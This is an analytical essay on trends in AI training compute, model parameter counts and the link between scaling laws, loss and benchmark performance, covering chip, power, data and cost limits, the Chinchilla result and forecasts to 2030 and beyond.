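The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, as expected from the growth in spending and in performance per dollar. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5. Growth in individual quarters can be far from the average. For example, the total computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

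Training runs have grown twice as fast as chip sales because the leading labs have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together holding 15–20%. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025.

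If two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the recent growth in chip sales, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years, or around spring 2029. They would reach the limit sooner because other labs want the same chips. After that, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

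A single training run is still far from this limit. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025 could perform about 2×10²⁹ operations in a year at 40% utilization, and training Grok 4 took 0.25% of that. A lab that ran short of chips could therefore keep its largest runs growing for a while by cutting back on experiments or on serving customers, though neither choice is attractive to a company that earns its revenue from those customers.

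Chip factories may have less room to increase AI chip production than these figures suggest. In the discussion of Nesov's essay, one commenter estimated that AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Production could grow quickly by taking over lines from other products, but only until AI chips used most of the lines. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

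### Power and the links between chips

Forecasters have most often named electricity as the first limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded in August 2024 that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by the end of the decade, and that power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. A run of that size would use 400 times the training compute of Grok 4. If the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year from July 2025, it would reach that size in early 2030. Epoch AI's limit therefore allows the trend to continue until then, but only at this slower rate.

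The power that a frontier training run draws has more than doubled every year. Compute has grown faster than power because new chips do more work per watt and longer runs add compute without increasing power draw. If developers add compute by enlarging clusters instead of lengthening runs, power demand will grow faster. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4–16 GW. Total US AI capacity was about 5 GW at the time of the projection, and training used about a third of it.

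No single site needs to supply all of that power. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips would slow right after GPT-5 because individual data centers couldn't get enough power. The author later added a note that this was probably wrong, since developers seemed to have learned to split training between sites. Splitting a run helps with local shortages, but the national grid still has to supply the total.

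Chips must also exchange data during training, and several forecasters expected this to stop compute growth much sooner. Lohn and Musser called it arguably the main obstacle to larger models and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread such models over many more processors than GPT-3 had used. In *The Transistor Cliff*, written in 2023, Constantin calculated that if the speed of reading data from memory became the limit, training compute could grow no more than 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Grok 4, released in 2025, used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The calculation assumed that existing memory technology would not improve, although that was where engineers had the most reason to improve it. Constantin had presented this as one scenario among several and listed ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that read memory less often.

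A more distant version of this limit comes from the time signals take to pass between chips. Training steps must run one after another, and this delay sets a minimum time for each. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would cap runs on current designs at between 3×10³⁰ and 1×10³² FLOP. The lower figure is 15 times the size Epoch AI considers feasible for 2030, a gap that growth at the present rate would close in less than two years.

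### Data

A shortage of text limits how useful more compute is, rather than how much developers can buy. The amount of text a model should train on grows roughly as the square root of its training compute, and newer designs need more text. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters process any one token, which saves computing. Nesov cites measurements showing that if one parameter in 32 is active, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about six times that of an ordinary model. Meta reported a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3, so the best ratio for such a model would be about 240 tokens per active parameter.

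A training run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP, the size that Nesov expected the largest 2026 systems to make possible, would use 400 trillion tokens if D = 240 × N and C = 6 × N × D. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP on a 2028 system would use 1,400 trillion. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 held about 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before filtering, and much of that is poor quality.

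Developers can use the same text more than once. In an experiment that Nesov cites, repeating text about five times worked nearly as well as using new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. Repetition nearly meets the 2026 system's need for text. The 2028 system would need 100 trillion good tokens repeated 14 times. A commenter objected that the experiment used far smaller datasets than today's models do, and that very large datasets probably already repeat the same ideas in different words, so further repetition might help less.

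None of this forces training compute to stop growing. Developers could spend it on video, or on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. But they have less reason to pay for a run five times larger if they don't have enough text of the same quality for it.

### Money

The best-known warning about cost came from Lohn and Musser in January 2022. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute and multiplied the compute by Google's cloud prices. They projected that the largest training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the entire US gross domestic product (GDP) by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. On the same trend, a single model would have needed every data-center GPU in the world for three years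 by the end of 2025.

They correctly concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years and might already have done so. Extended to June 2026, it would have reached about 5×10³⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of Grok 4. At the prices they used, Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion. They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected future progress to rely much less on increasing compute and advised governments to shift their attention towards talent. Instead, compute kept growing exponentially at a slower rate, which still multiplied the compute of the largest training run by more than 1,000 between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

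Total AI spending has since reached the scale that Lohn and Musser thought implausible for one model. They put the Apollo program at 2.2% of US GDP a year. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. This spending already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

Once the labs can no longer take a larger share of existing chips, total spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep their compute growing fourfold, even with performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

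The financial strain of this growth was already visible in autumn 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report. If its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, $81 billion will cover slightly less than one year of it. Revenue pays for much of Anthropic's computing and has grown very quickly, but a company whose compute spending grows this fast needs either record revenue growth every year or another record offering. Investors also had doubts, and the shares fell below their $83 offer price the week after the debut before recovering to almost $99 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

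### Growth after 2028

Nesov's essay gives the clearest estimate of what happens when spending stops rising. The raw speed of the largest training systems was set to grow about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and one of 400,000–500,000 newer chips at Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considered just about plausible. The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he considered unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

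Without growth in spending, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until 2050. In discussion, Nesov allowed for spending to rise by about 10% a year, which raises the rate to about 1.55-fold and moves the date to 2045. A commenter reached almost the same rate by multiplying 1.3-fold annual growth in chip production by 1.2-fold growth in chip efficiency. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations assume that AI doesn't earn enough to justify much larger investments.

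Another objection was that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink in a slower market, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut in the cost of a training system would save less than three of the 22 years, because it could happen only once.

The table shows how much difference each limit makes. The growth rates are alternatives, though the compute used in the largest runs could well grow at several of them in turn.

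| What sets the pace | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |
| Run length stops growing | 3.6× | 6.5 months | 46× |
| Growth in chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months | 16× |
| Cheaper chips and 10% more spending a year | 1.55× | 19 months | 3.7× |
| Cheaper chips alone | 1.4× | 25 months | 2.7× |

Every row still shows exponential growth, so if these estimates are right, the chart will show one or more kinks. A plateau would require flat spending and no further improvement in chips. That is possible, because chip progress is less steady than a single rate implies. Lohn and Musser found that the cloud price of a computation hardly changed from 2017 to 2021, and Epoch AI found performance per dollar almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, before a new generation of chips roughly doubled it. A crash in investment could also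 leave several years without a new record.

Other forecasters expect the present trend to last longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, concludes that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably keep growing exponentially to 2030. It names investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of a slowdown, and notes that the automation of AI research could change the trend in either direction. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considered a millionfold increase in compute over GPT-4 possible within expected costs and without government funding, although its figure counts improvements in algorithms as extra compute (CNAS, 2024).

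The disagreement about 2030 is small. Nesov's $140 billion system of 2028 could train a model with 5×10²⁸ FLOP, and two years of growth at 1.4-fold a year would bring that to about 1×10²⁹. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of what is feasible by 2030 is twice as much, a difference of about five months on the current trend. The main disagreement is about the 2030s, and it depends on whether AI brings in enough revenue by then to pay for systems that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's position in its May 2026 analysis is close to Nesov's. It expects the labs' compute growth to slow within a few years unless the economy changes fundamentally, but sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029.

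### Deliberate limits

Developers or governments could also slow training on purpose while money, chips and power were still available. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has since done this to some extent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced in November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage, which dates the delay to November through January and calls it "very substantial" in such a close race.

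A six-week delay would be hard to see on a chart of training compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, which is well within the error of a typical estimate. A single delay also moves the line to the right without making it less steep. If every developer added six weeks to each yearly generation of models, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 4.2-fold a year. If only one company waits, a competitor sets the record instead. Even Anthropic's own run may not end up smaller, because the company keeps adding chips during the delay.

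Legislation could have a larger effect because it would apply to everyone. Amodei proposes that governments be able to block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, but he considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. These waiting periods restrict how companies use a finished model and don't limit compute directly, so they would affect the trend mainly by delaying the next training run.

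A deliberate slowdown would produce the same kink in the compute trend as a shortage of money or chips, just as China's height limits and its credit squeeze both lead to fewer tall towers. Chip sales would help distinguish these causes. If investors pull back or factories reach capacity, growth in chip sales and in the size of training runs should slow together. If developers hold back by choice or by law, sales could keep growing for some time after the largest runs stop getting larger, because the extra chips could be used to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

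## Model size: why parameter counts parted from compute

Until 2020, models grew along with the compute used to train them, so parameter counts were a convenient stand-in for progress. Since then, training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, but model size has not kept up, and the leading models probably shrank in 2023 and 2024.

### The trend up to GPT-3 and its extrapolation

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, collected the parameter counts of 238 notable models. Sizes doubled about every 39 months from 1952 to 2018, then every 4.2 months until 2022. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, 1,500 times as many. By early 2022, the largest model of the same general design, MT-NLG, had 530 billion.

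If parameter counts had doubled every 4.2 months from GPT-3 onward, the largest models would have had more than a quadrillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, instead extrapolated from the slower growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters (an unofficial figure, because OpenAI didn't disclose the size), ten times as many as GPT-3 had less than three years earlier. At that pace, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. Two years later, no developer has announced the release of a model that large.

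The 2022 data already gave reason to doubt the steep trend line, which explained only 31% of the variation in model size. Villalobos and colleagues thought that two trends might describe the data better. Models below 20 billion parameters were doubling in size every eight months, while the 27 models above 70 billion, starting with GPT-3, showed no growth. Much of the apparent acceleration was therefore a single jump. But 27 models over two years are too few to show that growth had stopped, and the uncertainty range ran from a 60% yearly decline to 58% yearly growth.

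### The Chinchilla result

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training text. Most of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that this was a poor use of compute. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, using fewer tokens for larger models to keep the total compute the same. For each budget, the prediction error was lowest at an intermediate model size. That size and the corresponding number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute.

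They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had estimated the results of short runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones, before the rate had fallen. This made short runs look worse than they were and skewed the comparison in favor of larger models.

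The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula C = 6ND for training compute gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so the best size is N = √(C/120). GPT-3's budget of 3.15×10²³ FLOP would have been best spent on a model with 51 billion parameters and about 1 trillion tokens. The actual model was more than three times too large and trained on less than a third of the text it needed.

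Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule at a much larger scale. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

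This was a real test of the extrapolation, because the compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine in the experiment, but it was only one comparison. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, and its training text, which was four times as large, was more likely to include some of the test questions. Neither difference seems likely to explain such a wide gap across so many tests, and Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG, which was more than seven times its size.

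The two rules diverge quickly as compute grows. For Grok 4's estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's rule, extrapolated from GPT-3, gives about 38 trillion parameters, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 2 trillion. Switching to the Chinchilla rule can't alone explain why models shrank for two years, because the switch lowers the optimal size only once. After that, fivefold yearly growth in compute should still make models 2.2 times larger each year.

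### The cost of serving users

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. It ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. Answering users takes about 2N operations per token, so the lifetime cost is roughly

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model processes for users. Serving costs as much as training once T reaches three times D, which for Chinchilla would be 4.2 trillion tokens. Beyond that point most of the bill is for serving, and the only way to cut the computation per served token is to make N smaller. A developer can make up for the lost size by training on more text, which costs more once but saves money on every answer.

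Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference compute to the calculation. They found that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the Chinchilla ratio. The returns diminished, however, and formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help.

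Demand rose sharply after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and Erdil considers this a main reason why models shrank. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a version with 70 billion parameters, but the Llama 3 version used far more training compute. Developers also began to use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten tokens of working for every token the user sees has to be fast and cheap per token.

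### Smaller models in 2023 and 2024

Open-weight models provide the best evidence that models shrank, because anyone can download them and count their parameters. By late 2024, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) had better overall benchmark scores than the original GPT-4.

Erdil had to infer the size of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100–150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, released between the two, generated at most about 55. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what the hardware could do and estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. He estimated around 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive.

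These estimates are rough, partly because prices depend on profit margins as well as costs. Erdil warns that the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. But even at 400 billion parameters, GPT-4o would be less than a quarter of GPT-4's estimated size, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its magnitude.

### Total and active parameters

"Model size" has since become ambiguous, because most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. The active count is the correct N in C = 6ND.

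A model can have far more parameters than it uses for each token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). It sends each token to eight of 384 experts. It has about six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs less than a fifth of the computation per token.

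Extra experts still take up memory, because the hardware has to hold all of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the model's files take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits.

### Sizes in 2025 and 2026

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
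|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Published |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | – | Estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | – | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 400 billion | – | Estimate |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | – | Elon Musk's statement |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Published |
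| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Published |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Published |
| Grok V9-Medium | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | – | xAI's statement |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Published |

Open-weight models are growing again. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3.2, but only 1.3 times as many active ones. It was the largest open-weight model available in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It was still smaller than GPT-4's estimated size, so some of this growth is catching up. In July the Kimi team announced K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

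xAI's figures go down and then up. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported. But when xAI finished training V9-Medium in 2026, at 1.5 trillion, this was about three times the size of the model it was then offering to users, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). If both statements are right, xAI's main model had shrunk from 3 trillion parameters to about 500 billion in less than a year.

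In April 2026 Musk said that xAI was training larger models, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, but Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, as 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that its next generation of models should reach "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). That statement is vaguer than Musk's, but it appears in a securities filing, where false claims carry legal risk.

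The sizes of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are known only from estimates, which vary enormously. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models about obscure facts, such as the year an institution was founded. A model can't work these out from other knowledge, so it has to store them, and storage takes parameters. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models and used it to estimate the size of closed ones, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

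*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* describes an attempt to reproduce this result. Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which mostly helped small models, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li replied that reasonable settings gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The largest model used in the fit had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the highest estimates were extrapolations.

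The consultancy Omdia estimates that frontier models grew more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2021 and have grown by only about 5% a year since, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). The 5% can't be exact because so many sizes are undisclosed, but slow growth is consistent with the largest models of known size. Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, and Grok 4 had less than twice as many in 2025.

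Erdil expected sizes to recover, because the move to the Chinchilla rule could happen only once and better hardware makes larger models cheaper to run. In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Grok 4 is larger, if Musk's figure is right, but we can't tell whether the forecast was correct because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of their models.

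### Size as a measure of progress

AI capability kept rising in 2023 and 2024 while parameter counts plateaued. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the organization's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The leading models at that time were probably much smaller than GPT-4.

No physical limit had stopped the growth in size. Erdil calculated that the hardware of 2024 could have run a model with 100 trillion parameters, at 10–20 tokens a second and about $3,000 per million tokens. Few customers would have paid that price, which was 300 times GPT-4o's. In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Chipmakers also stopped racing for clock speed, and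 computers kept improving in other ways.

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of parameters a model needed to score above 60% on MMLU fell 18-fold. Chinchilla passed 60% in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and Scientific American reports that the smallest model to do so in 2024 had 3.8 billion. The magazine puts the smallest in 2022 at 540 billion, which is too high given Chinchilla's result.

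Knowledge of obscure facts is an exception. Li found that models released in 2026 recalled no more of these facts than models of the same size from 2023, and this result held in every check in the attempted reproduction. Total parameter count also predicted recall better than active parameter count. Similarly, according to the model description in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, V4-Flash reasons about as well as the larger V4-Pro when given more time to think, but remains slightly behind on pure knowledge tasks. Mixture-of-experts models can store more facts without much more computation per token, which may be one reason total parameter counts are rising again.

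Conversely, people could mistake the recent rise in total parameters for proof of faster progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, but the Kimi team gave it much more reinforcement learning. It scored 61% on the team's own test of long coding tasks, up from K3's 56% about three months earlier.

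## How more compute turns into more capability

Exponential growth in compute can produce progress that looks exponential, linear or flat, depending on the unit of measurement. Training a language model with five times as much compute lowers its prediction error by about 8% and, by a rough estimate, nearly triples the length of the tasks it can finish. A forecaster therefore needs to know how these units relate before extrapolating any of the trends.

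### Prediction error and scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their prediction error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 3.0 for 5%. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, which would be zero if every prediction were perfect.

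Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power of compute:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The formula held while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, but its exponent is only 0.05, so doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). That would take 8.6 years if compute grew fivefold a year, and 41 years if it grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, 1.4-fold a year.

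This formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. A more realistic formula adds a floor E:

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^α

More compute reduces only the second term, the reducible error. The Chinchilla paper fitted a curve with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent equivalent to about 0.15. On that fit, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times more compute, or 2.8 years at fivefold annual growth. With an α of 0.05 it would take a million times more, but that exponent was fitted without a floor, which makes it too low for a curve that has one. The Chinchilla fit gives the model a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total.

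The floor on loss is uncertain because estimating it means extending the fit to infinite compute. Wherever the floor is, loss will level off over time as it gets close, even if compute keeps growing exponentially.

### Diminishing returns

Charts of AI progress often plot compute on a logarithmic scale, which makes diminishing returns look like steady progress, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. When linear gains require exponentially more compute, computer scientists usually take it as a sign that the problem is intractable or the method is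 little better than brute force.

Ord points out that GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most other activities, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

The charts from 2020 are harder to read because both axes are logarithmic, and their ranges make each line run from corner to corner however shallow its slope. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th, whereas computer scientists rarely encounter powers above three.

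The arithmetic is right, but one divided by the loss is also a choice of unit. Loss is already a logarithm, and undoing the logarithm gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Ord's example, a million times more compute halves the loss from 6 to 3, which reduces perplexity 20-fold, from 403 to 20. Ord also counts the bend in Chinchilla's curve, plotted with both axes logarithmic, against scaling. But a floor on the loss would produce the same bend, so it may reflect how unpredictable text is more than any weakness in the training method.

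The labs don't dispute that returns on compute diminish. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, quotes a blog post in which Sam Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". MacKenzie suggests that labs keep spending partly because they expect the winner to take most of the market, so even a slightly better model could be worth a great deal.

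### Small drops in error, large gains in use

Ord accepts that the value of a model may grow much faster than its accuracy. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, labs can keep scaling up until they run out of another resource, such as power or data.

OpenAI's figures give this reply some support. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November post by the company's chief scientist, reports the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on code they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76, only 23% below that of GPT-3.5.

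However, nobody could have predicted those results from the loss, an objection that Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Small drops in loss have come with large gains, but forecasters can't tell from the loss alone which abilities the next drop will bring. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, a prediction that observers can check later.

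The loss has also fallen much less smoothly than the formula implies. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. With fivefold yearly growth in compute and the 2020 exponent, a loss of 0.9 would fall by about 0.07 a year. The actual decline was about a third of that rate in the first period and more than twice that rate in the second.

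One explanation, which the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, then released the accumulated improvements at once in about March 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artifact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of data. Raschka takes the figures as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Without that axis, the data can't show whether the scaling law has changed.

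Another reply to Ord is that diminishing returns matter less while the inputs grow exponentially. If ability is proportional to the logarithm of compute, and compute grows by a constant factor each year, ability rises by a constant amount each year. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, also depended on exponential growth in demand. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Each further cut takes twice as much production as the last, but the cuts come at regular intervals if production keeps growing exponentially.

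On this view, slower growth in compute would slow progress but not stop it. If growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, ability would rise at 21% of its earlier pace (ln 1.4/ln 5), so progress that used to take one year would take almost five. The comparison with Moore's law is limited, though, because most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Only the growth from cheaper chips resembles Moore's law, and that growth is the most likely to last.

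### Why test scores follow S-curves

Test scores have a different shape because they can't go above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as a logistic function of the difference between a model's ability a and a test's difficulty d:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(a − d)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Extra ability hardly raises the score far below that point, where almost every question is still too hard, or far above it, where almost every question is already easy. The slope s is large when the questions are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short range of ability. In practice, the limits are rarely exactly 0% and 100%. Guessing gives a score of 25% on questions with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

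Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, without using dates or compute. The estimated ability of the leading models still rose in a roughly straight line over time. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, estimated ability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. The average slope implies that five times as much compute adds 0.27 units of ability. Ho and colleagues also found that one more unit goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long.

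The table combines these estimates with the 2020 scaling law. It assumes that compute grows fivefold each year, that algorithms don't improve, and that the model's ability matches the difficulty of an invented test with s = 4 in year four.

| Year | Compute | Loss (start = 1) | Ability gained | Test score | Time horizon (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 10% | 7 |
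| 4 | 625 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 50% | 54 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 90% | 400 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.53 | 2.16 | 99% | 2,900 |

Ability rises at a constant rate and the time horizon grows exponentially, but someone who saw only the test score would see a slow start, a breakthrough and then a plateau. The numbers are rough. The three Llama families give different slopes, and the time horizon could be growing anywhere from twofold to just over threefold a year.

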